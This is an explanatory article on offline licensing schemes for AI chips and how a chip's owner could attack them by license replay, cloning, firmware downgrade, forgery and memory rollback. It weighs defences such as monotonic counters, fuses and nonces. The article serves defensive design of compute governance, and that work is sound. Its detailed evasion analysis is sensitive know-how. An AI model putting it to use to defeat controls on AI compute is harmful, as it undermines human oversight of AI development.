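# Protocol attacks on AI chip licenses: replay, cloning, firmware downgrade and forged licenses

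## How an AI chip license works and what its attacker controls

An AI chip license is a signed digital message that permits one chip to do a stated amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it halts or slows down until its owner loads another license. The issuer, which signs the licenses, could be a regulator, a manufacturer or a group of them. The chip and issuer don't need a live connection, because the owner can request licenses by email and carry them to the machine on a storage device. Researchers usually call this scheme offline licensing. These licenses differ from export licenses, which are a government's legal permission to ship chips abroad.

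Someone who wants to run a chip without the issuer's consent can attack its circuits with probes and lasers, or leave the silicon intact and attack the protocol. The protocol consists of the messages, the records the chip keeps, the versions of its firmware (its built-in control software) and the keys that sign licenses and firmware. Protocol attacks deserve attention early in a design because an attack that works on one chip will often work on ten thousand with little extra effort.

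### Why an issuer would want to stop a chip

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Large-scale smuggling undermines those controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026, in *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*, that analysts estimated the smuggling at up to 1.5 million GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Export controls apply at the point of sale and at the border, and a chip that gets past both works normally for whoever has it.

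A stolen chip that needs licenses would soon run out of them, and the smuggler would have to keep filing false applications to get more, according to Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), which contains the most detailed public design for a chip licensing scheme. If an inspector found chips missing from a data center, the issuer could stop licensing them. It could also delay licenses more widely if someone discovered a very dangerous capability in a new AI system. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that the issuer could withhold licenses from an owner who refuses to take part in a legally required verification process.

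In all of these cases the issuer enforces the license by refusing to renew it. A chip that needs regular renewals halts if it doesn't receive one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that the simpler method of sending an "off" signal would not work, because the signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. With renewals, an honest owner's chips also halt if the connection to the issuer fails for long enough, so Petrie suggests licenses that last for days and emergency routes for delivering them, such as satellite links.

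Firmware-based offline licensing has been proposed for international agreements on AI as well as for export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for such agreements and found it in three. It appeals there because inspectors would have less to do on site.

### Whether anyone uses them

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have deployed such a license on an AI chip. The industry does have a way to check where chips are, which can reveal that a chip is in the wrong country but does not stop it from working. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

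The Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating in November 2026 as part of the annual defense bill, would require a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's staff telling him privately that they could of course do it.

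Researchers disagree about how far away licensing is. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering of computation as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) gives a similar assessment of enforcement mechanisms in general, but takes it from an earlier survey and so adds little independent evidence. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that offline licensing does not exist on current hardware and cannot be retrofitted to chips that lack certain firmware.

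Petrie was much more optimistic in 2024. He guessed that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, so existing chips might support licensing within a year. The chips would need to verify their firmware, block older versions, and have permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily modify. He read Nvidia's public documentation as implying that its H100, a data-center GPU, had all of these features. Two years later, there is no public sign that anyone has tried. But his estimate differs from Ansari's partly because they are assessing different products. Ansari assesses hardware that counts arithmetic operations and could support a treaty between rivals, while Petrie's minimal version counts clock cycles in firmware and, he concedes, would be open to physical attack.

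*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites one commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a processor. It shows that a manufacturer can make a chip's functions depend on a license. It is weaker evidence that the restriction would stop a determined attacker, because companies do not usually design commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, as CNAS observes.

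### The building blocks

A license scheme rests on a few standard tools from computer security.

Digital signatures let a chip verify that a message came from the issuer. The issuer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. It uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one digit of the message changes. Forging a signature with only the public key would take an impractical amount of computing. The chip needs no secret of its own to check a license, so an attacker gains nothing by reading out the public key.

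Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. In a firmware-based scheme, the firmware includes the code that checks licenses, so an owner might try to install firmware without that code. The usual defense is secure boot, in which the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware at start-up and runs the firmware only if the signature is genuine. The scheme therefore uses two signing keys, the manufacturer's for firmware and the issuer's for licenses.

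A chip's fuses are bits that circuitry can write once and never reset. They suit values that must never decrease, such as the oldest firmware version the chip may run or a monotonic counter, which is a stored number that can only go up. Flash memory also keeps its contents without power, but anyone with access to it can usually rewrite it.

A nonce is a value used only once. If the chip puts a new random number in each request and the issuer signs an answer containing that number, a saved answer will not match a later request. Petrie's 2025 design depends on nonces throughout, while his 2024 design normally keeps a record of used licenses instead.

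### Petrie's license, step by step

Petrie's 2024 design is a good example because it is deliberately minimal. Each license is a small file that contains the number of clock cycles it permits, the device ID of the chip it is for, and a license ID, a number that distinguishes it from other licenses. The issuer signs all of this with its private key. The license has no expiry date.

The procedure begins once secure boot has finished.

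1. The chip looks in its permanent memory for a license that is valid and unused. Ideally the memory holds several, so that work need not stop while the owner fetches another.
2. If it finds none, it sends an error message requesting more licenses and performs no computation until a valid one arrives.
3. If it finds one, it stores the license ID securely as used. It then raises its usage allowance, the amount of work it may still do, by the number of cycles in the license.
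4. While the chip runs, it subtracts clock cycles from the allowance. At zero it halts and returns to step 1.

Whether a license counts as valid and unused depends on four checks:

- The device ID in the license must match the chip's own.
- The license ID must be larger than the largest one the chip has already used.
- The number of cycles must be reasonable, for example not negative.
- The signature must fit the message and the issuer's public key.

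The check for a negative number of cycles probably protects against the issuer's own mistakes, since only the issuer can produce a signed license. Software that misreads a negative number can easily turn it into an enormous positive one.

The signature check has a dependency that is easy to miss. The chip compares the signature with a public key that sits inside the firmware, and the only thing protecting that key from substitution is the manufacturer's signature on the firmware as a whole. An owner who could run altered firmware would not need to break the issuer's cryptography. They could put in a public key of their own and sign their own licenses, or just delete the check. This is why secure boot has to come before everything else. (The 2025 design removes the dependency by wiring the public key into the circuit.)

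In step 3, the chip records the license as used before it adds the cycles. If it added the cycles first, an owner could cut the power between the two operations and restart with a license that the chip had not recorded as used. Cutting the power later does not help the owner either, because Petrie's chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers down. Preserving that allowance would require memory that only the chip can rewrite, which is harder to provide than memory whose contents can change in only one direction.

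Petrie's example license permits 10^15 clock cycles. He does not specify a clock rate, but at 1.8 GHz, or 1.8 billion cycles per second, the conversion is

10^15 ÷ (1.8 × 10^9) ≈ 556,000 seconds ≈ 6.4 days.

A chip running all year would therefore use about 57 licenses, and a data center with 10,000 chips would need more than half a million. Renewal would clearly have to be automated, but the volume seems manageable. The license size also determines the most work an honest owner can lose to a power failure and how long a chip can keep running after loading its last license. Smaller licenses reduce both but require more frequent renewals, a trade-off that O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question.

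The 6.4 days are running time, not calendar time. At 1.2 GHz the same license would last 9.6 days, and on a chip that is switched off it would last indefinitely. An issuer who stops signing today can calculate how many licensed cycles remain but not when they will run out. An owner who expects trouble might stockpile valid licenses, leaving them unused.

Petrie wants only to enable or disable a chip, and clock cycles are a suitable measure of use for that purpose because every AI chip can count them and they track usage time closely. A chip probably also has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list many alternative measures, including arithmetic operations, energy and the volume of data moving to and from memory, some of which would give a better idea of what the chip was doing. Halting the chip is also the bluntest way to enforce a license, and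 O'Gara and colleagues consider slowing it down or restricting a single function, such as memory transfers, as well.

### What the attacker controls

Chip security has traditionally protected a device's user from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues stress that with AI chip licenses, the user may be the attacker. This could be a hostile state or a criminal, but it could also be a company that wants to keep training a model after its licenses run out.

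The owner has the chip and its host computer, and controls the network between that computer and the issuer, along with every file outside the chip. All requests and licenses pass through the owner's equipment, so the owner can read, delay or drop them, or save them and send them again later. The owner can also copy an external memory chip and restore the copy a month later, which is called state rollback because the device loses track of everything that happened in between. They can cut the power at any moment, including halfway through a write. Petrie's 2025 paper likewise treats everything outside the circuit that checks licenses as untrusted. The parts that only carry messages therefore need much less protection, since a good protocol must remain secure even if the owner controls them.

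At the start, the owner does not have the issuer's or the manufacturer's private key, although theft could change that. They also cannot read the device key, a secret signing key inside the chip that lets it prove its identity. Finally, the owner is assumed not to alter the silicon or disturb its circuits, which favors the defender. Petrie's 2025 paper discusses ion beams that can edit individual circuits, and voltage or laser pulses that can make a chip skip a check. If such an attack succeeds, even a flawless protocol will not help.

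Treating protocol attacks separately is still reasonable because their costs scale differently. An attacker can copy a file without the delicate work that editing a circuit requires on each chip. Petrie's 2024 paper gives priority to attacks that someone could apply at low cost to thousands of chips.

CNAS, as quoted by O'Gara and colleagues, distinguishes three settings by how hard a chip's owner will try to break the license. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large amounts and do not care who finds out. Petrie's 2025 paper mainly considers a covert attacker, a secret project with a billion dollars and hardware expertise. Its more ambitious goal is to resist a state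 that openly tries to unlock the chips it holds.

The setting affects which protections an issuer can rely on. Physical inspections deter people who fear discovery, and CNAS suggests that hardware that shows signs of tampering, without preventing it, could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. But a protocol attack may leave no mark on the chip. An inspector looking for scratches or a broken seal could pass a machine that has been reusing the same license for a year, so a covert attacker has good reason to try the protocol first. In the open setting, the issuer will presumably have stopped signing licenses already. The relevant attacks are then those that need no further cooperation from the issuer, only old licenses, old firmware or a stolen key.

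### Why a valid signature is not enough

In the simplest possible license, the issuer signs the message "run for 10^15 cycles" and sends it to a customer with 1,000 chips, intending to let one chip run for about 6.4 days.

The signature prevents the customer from changing 10^15 to 10^18 or writing a second message of the same kind. But the customer can load the file onto all 1,000 chips, and every chip will accept it because the signature is genuine. When the allowance runs out after 6.4 days, the customer can load the same file again. Over a year of continuous running, the customer gets nearly 57,000 times the work that the issuer agreed to, without breaking any cryptography. A chip can use the signature to check who wrote the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not which chip the message was for or whether that chip has already used it.

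Petrie's other two fields fill these gaps. With a device ID in the message, 999 of the chips will reject it. With a license ID, the remaining chip can compare the number with its record and reject the file the second time. The customer cannot edit either field without invalidating the signature. However, each check compares the license with something stored on the customer's premises, and it is only as good as the customer's inability to change that something. The main attacks on the protocol follow from this:

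- Replay is presenting a genuine license again after it has been used, and it succeeds if the chip has no reliable record of past licenses or the owner can restore an earlier copy of that record.
- Cloning is using one chip's license or identity on other chips, and it succeeds if the owner can change a device ID or copy a device key.
- A firmware downgrade is a return to an older version that lacks the license check or contains a known flaw, and secure boot alone will allow it because the manufacturer's signature on the old version is still genuine.
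- Forgery is signing new licenses without the issuer's consent, and it succeeds if the attacker obtains the issuer's private key or finds a way to make the issuer's systems use it.

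## Stopping reuse with a record of used licenses

A chip can refuse a replayed license only if it has a record of using it, so this defense depends on a small amount of data stored on the owner's premises.

### Numbering the licenses

In Petrie's design, the issuer numbers licenses in order, so the chip can store just the largest ID it has used and accept only licenses with larger IDs. The chip could instead store every used ID, but that list would keep growing, and a chip has little memory that its owner cannot rewrite.

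Suppose the record is at 41. When the chip accepts license 42, the record becomes 42, and the chip then rejects license 42 and every lower-numbered license, including any it never ran. An owner who mistakenly loads license 44 when the record is at 41 can therefore no longer use licenses 42 and 43. That loss seems tolerable when a chip needs a new license only about every six days.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a slightly different check, in which the chip rejects any license ID "lower" than the one it used most recently. This means the chip accepts an ID equal to the one on record (>= instead of >). After using license 42, it accepts license 42 again, adds another 10^15 clock cycles to the usage allowance and writes 42 over 42. Because the record stays the same, the owner can keep reusing that one license to run the chip forever.

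This is almost certainly a wording error, since the aim stated in the same sentence is to prevent reuse. But an engineer who implemented it literally might not notice, because the chip would still correctly reject license 41 after license 42. Loading the same license twice in a row would expose the error.

The starting value can lead to the same mistake. O'Gara and colleagues number licenses from zero. If the chip's record also starts at zero, the strict rule rejects the first license, because 0 is not greater than 0, and a designer may be tempted to fix this by loosening the comparison. Numbering the licenses from 1 is safer.

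O'Gara and colleagues also number licenses in one sequence per chip operator, but a separate sequence for each chip would work better. If an operator has 1,000 chips, one of them might receive licenses 1, 1,001 and 2,001. The strict comparison still blocks replay if each license names its chip. But if the operator then sells the chip to a company whose own sequence has only reached 300, the chip will reject the new owner's genuine licenses until their numbers pass 2,001. Large gaps are also a problem for a counter made of fuses, because it burns one fuse for each step and a jump of 1,000 would use up 1,000 fuses.

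If each chip has its own sequence of license IDs, the issuer only has to store one number per device ID. If an owner loses a license file before loading it, the issuer can send the same file again, because the chip will accept it only once. The chip can also refuse a license ID far above the last one it recorded. Without that check, one mistaken license with a very high ID would make the chip reject everything the issuer signed afterwards.

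### Recording before crediting

Petrie's chip records a license as used before it credits the cycles, in case the owner cuts the power between the two steps. The order would matter more if the allowance survived a power cut, but in his design it does not.

| Order | If power-off erases the allowance | If the allowance survives power-off |
|---|---|---|
| Record, then credit | The owner loses the license | The owner loses the license |
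| Credit, then record | The license stays valid, and any work before the cut was free | The license stays valid, and its cycles are already in the allowance |

The bottom right cell is a serious problem for the issuer, because the owner can repeat the trick and gain 10^15 cycles each time. The bottom left cell could also be a problem if the record sits in a separate memory chip. The gap between the two changes normally lasts a fraction of a second, so the chip can do little work in it. But an owner who found a way to block the write to that memory could keep the gap open for the whole 6.4 days that the license lasts, and then cut the power. The chip should therefore write the record, read it back to make sure it changed, and only then credit the cycles.

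With this order, an honest owner loses the license if the power fails in the gap, and the issuer can't safely replace it on request because anyone could claim to have lost one. Such a loss should be very rare. If the gap lasts 100 milliseconds and the chip loads a license every 6.4 days, fewer than one power failure in five million will fall inside it. In Petrie's design, any other power failure also wipes out the remaining allowance, so the gap adds almost nothing to the owner's losses from power failures.

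A power cut can also interrupt the write itself, which O'Gara and colleagues warn may leave storage improperly updated. Flash memory, for instance, usually has to erase a block before writing to it again. If the power fails after the erasure but before the write, the record is blank, and a chip that reads a blank record as zero will accept every license it has already used. A common precaution is to keep two copies and update them in turn, so that one is always intact. If neither copy is readable, the chip should halt.

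The same reasoning applies to a chip that saves its allowance so that it survives a restart. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving fast-changing values to flash at intervals, such as once an hour, because constant writing is slow and wears the flash out. If the chip runs for an hour and then saves the reduced allowance, the owner can run it for 59 minutes, cut the power, restart with the old figure and do it again. To prevent this, the chip has to deduct each hour before running it, so that the owner loses up to an hour of allowance in a power cut instead of gaining unlicensed time. O'Gara and colleagues pair the hourly saves with a capacitor, which stores enough energy for the chip to save the exact figure as the power fails. That would spare honest owners the loss, as long as nobody can disconnect the capacitor.

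### A gate that uses each approval once

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a working circuit that implements both rules, a hardware gate for a small accelerator that runs a language model. El-Hadedy built the gate on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The software that submits jobs runs on a processor next to the accelerator and is untrusted. A separate board, the authority, decides which jobs may run.

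The authority encrypts each job together with a sequence number and attaches a tag, a check value that only someone with the secret key can compute. (Petrie's issuer uses a signature for this purpose.) The gate then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes in the whole job and checks the tag.
2. It checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before.
3. It stores the new number.
4. It sends the job's 12 settings to the accelerator, with the start command last.

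If something fails during step 4, the job is lost, because the gate has already counted it as used.

The gate passes nothing on until it has checked the whole job. In a software simulation, El-Hadedy compared this with a simpler rule that checks each setting separately and passes it on. The untrusted software combined the first part of one approved job with the rest of another, which started an unapproved job in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts under the simpler rule and in none under the gate's rule. The gate also ignores attempts to overwrite a job while it is being checked. A license chip needs equivalent protections. One signature should cover all of a license's fields, and the chip should copy the license into its own memory before checking it, so that the host computer can't swap the file after the check but before the chip uses it.

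On real hardware, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. El-Hadedy had altered 12,600 of these, for example by changing an address or the tag, and they failed the tag check. The other 2,100 were exact copies of jobs that had already run, so they passed the tag check but failed the sequence check. After every rejection the gate accepted a fresh approved job, so failed attacks did not stop it from working.

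The 2,100 repeats are fairly weak evidence by themselves because they all exercise the same simple comparison. El-Hadedy's proof is more convincing. It shows that 33 properties of the gate's source code hold for all possible inputs, including that the stored number never decreases and that it already includes the current job when release begins. El-Hadedy then introduced 12 faults one at a time, including a missing comparison and a number stored too late, and the proof failed each time. The proof covers the source code, not the finished circuit, and assumes that the cipher works.

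The gate adds about 10 microseconds to the start of a job, which then takes 13 microseconds instead of 3. This delay was between about 0.5% and 1.4% of the accelerator's running time. A chip that loads a license once a week could tolerate a check thousands of times slower.

The gate's record does not survive a restart, because a reset clears both the stored number and the key. El-Hadedy therefore assumes that untrusted software cannot reset the gate, and that trusted software loads a new key after each restart, which makes all earlier jobs fail the tag check. These assumptions may be reasonable when the attacker is software. But the owner of an AI chip can reset it by unplugging it, so a license chip that relies on this kind of record has to keep it in non-volatile memory.

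### Restoring an old record

Permanent memory exposes the chip to state rollback, in which the owner restores an earlier copy of the record. Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, a 2011 paper on protecting a program's saved data, distinguish this from replay. In a replay the attacker sends an old message to a device whose memory is intact. In a rollback the attacker changes the memory back. The owner of a license chip would combine them:

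1. While the record stands at 41, copy the memory that holds it.
2. Load license 42 and run the chip until the allowance is gone.
3. Switch the chip off and write the old copy back.
4. Restart the chip, which now finds 41 in its record, and load license 42 again.

The chip has applied the strict rule correctly both times.

If the chip signs its record with its own key, the owner can no longer write in an arbitrary number, but Petrie points out that the owner can still restore an old record whole. The old record's signature is genuine because the chip produced it. Encryption does not prevent this either, since the owner can copy a record without reading it.

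Researchers have studied this problem mostly for trusted execution environments, the parts of a processor that protect a program from whoever operates the machine. A cloud customer who distrusts the cloud company is in roughly the same position as a license issuer who distrusts a chip's owner. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank account with a balance of 300. The attacker pays out 100 and then 200, restarts the program from its first saved state, and has 300 to spend again. A chip's owner could try to restore a license's usage allowance in the same way.

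The program can't detect the attack by inspecting its saved data more carefully. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the data for checking a disk is on the same disk, an attacker can restore both together. If the attacker does this while the machine is off, the program can't distinguish the result from an ordinary crash. Something outside the owner's reach therefore has to keep a record that time has passed.

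The usual solution is a monotonic counter. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Each time the program saves its data, it increments the counter and signs a short digest of the data together with the counter's new value. After a restart, it compares the value in the saved data with the counter. An old copy fails this check because it contains an old value.

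Parno and colleagues describe a weakness in this procedure. If the machine crashes after the counter advances but before the program saves its data, the counter will be one step ahead of every saved copy, and the program will permanently refuse to run. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, add that the program cannot tell a crash from an attack, so it may flag an honest operator as an attacker.

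Parno and colleagues solve this by letting the program repeat only its last request after a crash. They require the program to be deterministic, so it gives the same answer the second time and the attacker learns nothing new. This does not work for chip licenses, because a chip that repeats its last license does another 10^15 cycles of work, which is what the issuer is trying to prevent.

However, a license chip can mostly avoid the weakness, because its record is a single number that the counter itself can store. If the counter is at 41, the chip accepts license 42, advances the counter to 42 and credits the cycles, without a separate file that could disagree with the counter. The problem returns if the chip also saves its remaining allowance, but even then the chip does not have to refuse forever. It could treat a mismatch as an allowance of zero and wait for the next license.

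License chips also have an easier task because an issuer needs them only to detect a rollback, not to recover the lost data. Chu and colleagues draw this distinction, and their own system recovers the data by copying disk writes to other machines. This slowed most of their tests by at most 19%, but slowed one with very frequent saves much more. A chip that finds a stale record and halts has protected the license scheme, and an owner who caused the problem has little ground for complaint. The copies would be of doubtful use anyway if the other machines belonged to the same owner.

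### Where to keep the record

Ordinary flash, which the owner can usually rewrite, is the worst choice. Several other kinds of memory offer some protection.

Replay-protected memory is a section of a storage chip that accepts only authenticated writes. The storage chip and the processor share a secret key. Each write command carries a check value that depends on the key and on a counter inside the storage chip that increases with every write. If an owner records a command and sends it again, the storage chip rejects it because the counter has increased. For reads, the processor sends a random number and the storage chip includes it in its authenticated answer, so the processor can detect an old answer.

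The weak point is when the two parts first agree on the key. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024), which describes a system that ties saved files to a counter, assumes that someone trustworthy handles this step. If an AI chip would pair with any blank memory, its owner could install a new one and start again from zero. Pairing the parts once, at the factory, would prevent this but make repairs harder.

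Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with protected memory and monotonic counters. Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, once offered counters too, but Matetic and colleagues found that it stored them in the same flash memory as the computer's start-up software. Removing a battery from the circuit board or reinstalling Intel's supporting software deleted all the counters. A license chip that treated a missing counter as zero would then accept all its old licenses. Newer environments for servers, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV, have no trusted counters of their own, according to Burke and colleagues, so a designer who planned to use a counter on the host computer might not find one.

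Matetic and colleagues propose that machines keep counters for one another. When one machine saves its data, it sends the new counter value to the rest of the group, and after a restart it retrieves the latest value from them. An attacker has to reset the whole group to defeat this. That is hard for someone who has broken into one server, but a company that owns all the machines may be able to do it by switching them all off.

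The table gives the limits that these studies report. Where they disagree, the hardware probably differs.

| Memory | Writes before it fails | Time per write | How an owner might undo the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flash | Limited by wear | Varies | Restore an old copy |
| TPM memory (Parno and colleagues) | About 100,000 | 34–82 ms | Swap the module, if the chip does not check which one it is using |
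| TPM counter (Hartono and colleagues) | 300,000 to 1.4 million | About 25 ms | The same |
| SGX counter (Matetic and colleagues) | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | Delete it by removing a battery |
| Replay-protected memory (Hartono and colleagues) | About 4.3 billion | About 20 ms | Fit a blank memory, if the chip will pair with it |
| Counters on other machines (Matetic and colleagues) | No limit | 1–2 ms on a fast local network | Reset the whole group |
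| Fuses (Petrie) | Tens or hundreds of spare bits | Not reported | None without a physical attack |

Much of this research is about speed and wear, because a busy server may save its data many times a second. Parno and colleagues calculate that writing to TPM memory once a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. The TPM standard requires counters to support only one increment every five seconds. An SGX counter incremented once a minute would last two years.

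Licenses require far fewer writes. A chip that uses 57 a year could record them in TPM memory rated for 100,000 writes for more than 1,700 years. Even if the chip also saved its allowance every hour, the memory would last about 11 years, which is longer than most AI chips stay in use. Except for fuses, a designer can largely ignore the two middle columns and choose the memory whose records are hardest to undo.

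### The fuse budget

By that standard, fuses are the best option. Petrie recommends using spare fuses to count licenses, since the chip already depends on fuses to block old firmware. An attacker who could reset them would have defeated the scheme anyway. But a chip may have only "10s or 100s" of spare bits, and he could not tell from public documentation how many Nvidia's H100 has.

Each license uses up at least one bit, because a burned fuse can't be reset. Every new count has to burn at least one more fuse, so 100 fuses can record at most 100 changes, whatever code the designer uses. Ordinary memory can count to 1,023 with ten bits because its bits can switch back to 0. Going from 3 to 4 in binary, for example, changes 011 to 100, which clears two bits. *Ariadne*, another design for protecting saved data, flips only one bit per change, the theoretical minimum, but it uses memory whose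 bits can flip back.

Suppose that a chip has 100 spare bits and must last five years, or 1,825 days. If it runs continuously, each license has to cover

1,825 ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days.

At 1.8 GHz that is about 2.8 × 10^15 clock cycles, nearly three times Petrie's example license. With daily licenses, the chip would need 1,825 bits.

Restarts make this worse. Petrie's chip loses its allowance when it powers down, so it has to load another license, and burn another fuse, each time it starts up. If the chip is to last T days, each license covers L days and the chip restarts R times, the number of bits it needs is at most about

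T ÷ L + R.

This is a worst case, in which the restarts come just after the chip has loaded a license. For a chip that lasts five years, it gives the following figures:

| License length | No restarts | Monthly restarts | Weekly restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,825 bits | 1,885 bits | 2,085 bits |
| 6.4 days | 284 bits | 344 bits | 544 bits |
| 18 days | 100 bits | 160 bits | 360 bits |
| 46 days | 40 bits | 100 bits | 300 bits |

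To last five years with monthly restarts, a chip with 100 spare bits might need licenses of 46 days. It could then run for a month and a half after receiving its last license, but Petrie's later work recommends licenses that last for days. With weekly restarts, 100 bits would not be enough for five years, because the restarts alone would use 260.

Faults can use up the fuses even faster. If a chip loads a license every time it starts, the owner has stored enough licenses, and a software error restarts the machine every five minutes, 100 fuses will be gone in just over eight hours. After that, the chip can never record another license and has to stay off. A disgruntled employee could cause this deliberately. To reduce the risk, the chip could wait until it has work to do before loading a license, and the issuer could limit how many unused licenses an owner holds, which it has other reasons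 to do.

A designer can also have the chip burn fuses only for restarts, one each time it loads its first license after a restart. Each license is valid for only one fuse count. While the power stays on, the chip tracks license IDs in ordinary working memory, much as El-Hadedy's gate does. A restart wipes that memory, but burning the next fuse invalidates all earlier licenses. The chip could then use daily or even hourly licenses without burning more fuses. A supply of 100 fuses would cover 100 restarts, and monthly restarts over five years would use 60 of them.

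The owner would have to obtain new licenses after every restart, or hold a few that the issuer had signed in advance for the next fuse count. If the issuer accepts having to provide new licenses after each restart, the fuse is unnecessary. The chip could instead generate a random number at start-up and request a license that contains it, which is Petrie's fallback for chips without spare secure memory.

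## Stopping reuse with a fresh challenge for each license

Petrie's 2024 design used random nonces only as a fallback, but his 2025 design uses them as the main defense. The chip keeps no record of used licenses and accepts only a license issued in response to its latest nonce.

### The exchange

1. The chip generates a nonce, keeps it in its working memory as pending, and passes it to the host computer.
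2. The owner sends the nonce to the issuer, over a network or on a storage device.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a message containing the nonce and an amount of work.
4. The chip checks the signature and compares the nonce in the license with the pending one.
5. If both checks succeed, the chip erases the pending nonce and then adds the work to its usage allowance.
6. It generates another nonce for the next license.

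The order in step 5 matters for much the same reason as recording a license before crediting it. If the chip credited the work first, an owner who loaded a second copy of the file before the step finished could get credit for it twice.

State rollback doesn't help the owner here. They can restore every file and every external memory chip to an earlier state, but the pending nonce is stored only inside the chip and is lost when the chip loses power. The allowance has to be lost at the same time, or the owner could keep restoring a full one.

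The word "nonce" has a second use in cryptography. The cipher in El-Hadedy's hardware gate needs a 128-bit nonce that differs for every message under the same key. This nonce keeps the encryption secure, but the gate uses the sequence number to check that a message is recent.

### Petrie's security blocks

Petrie's 2025 design builds this exchange into small circuits called security blocks and puts thousands of them in each chip. Every block has its own random generator, signature checker and allowance. It also performs a simple task the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. Petrie calls this essential logic.

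The allowance is zero when the power comes on, so a block does nothing useful until it receives a license. A valid license raises the allowance by a stated amount, and each operation lowers it by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops performing its task and the chip's computations go wrong. Since the blocks act independently, the owner needs a separate license for each one.

Other circuitry on the chip has to collect the nonces and deliver the licenses. This could be a small control processor like those already in Nvidia's chips.

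The signature checker takes up most of a block. Petrie cites a design with about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, while a random number generator can need as few as 70 transistors. At roughly 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Petrie uses so many blocks mainly to resist physical attack. In the protocol, they mainly multiply the number of nonces, which affects both the chance that a nonce repeats and the resources needed to run the scheme.

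### How likely a nonce is to repeat

If a block ever generates a nonce that matches one in an old license, that license will work again. Petrie puts the chance of this at about 10^-25 for a new 128-bit nonce, assuming that the issuer has signed 36 × 10^12 licenses. But the inputs in his footnote give a tenth of that total:

1,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licenses a day × 5 years × 365 days = 3.65 × 10^12.

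The printed total fits 10,000 blocks per chip, the number he uses to estimate chip area, so he probably changed one figure and not the other. The discrepancy makes no practical difference because there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible nonces. The chance of a match is about 10^-26 with the smaller total and 10^-25 with the larger one. The calculations below use the larger total, 3.65 × 10^13.

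Petrie's figure is for a single nonce, and an owner who can make a block generate new ones can keep trying. If the owner draws q nonces of n bits each and has N old licenses, the expected number of matches is

q × N ÷ 2^n.

When the result is well below 1, it is also approximately the chance of getting any match. Suppose that every block on all million chips draws 1,000 nonces a second for five years, for a total of about 1.6 × 10^21. Even if the owner had all 3.65 × 10^13 licenses from the first day, the chance of any match would be about 1 in 6,000, and a match would allow half a day's work from one block.

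A shorter nonce gives much less protection. In Petrie's main design, only the nonce ties a license to a block, so a license for any block in the world will work if its nonce matches. If the license also named its block, an attacker could use only that block's own past licenses, which would number 3,650 after five years.

| Nonce | Old licenses that might fit | Chance per draw | Average wait at 1,000 draws a second |
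|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, license names its block | 3,650 | 1 in 1.2 million | 20 minutes |
| 64 bits, license does not name its block | 3.65 × 10^13 | 1 in 505,000 | 8 minutes |
| 64 bits, license names its block | 3,650 | 1 in 5 × 10^15 | 160,000 years |
| 128 bits, license does not name its block | 3.65 × 10^13 | 1 in 9 × 10^24 | 300 trillion years |

In the second row, all 10,000 blocks on a chip would typically find a match within about an hour and a half, and each match would last half a day, so the owner could keep the chip running indefinitely. This worst case assumes that the owner has collected every license ever issued. Someone who had only the licenses for their own 10,000 chips would wait about 14 hours per match, slightly longer than the license lasts.

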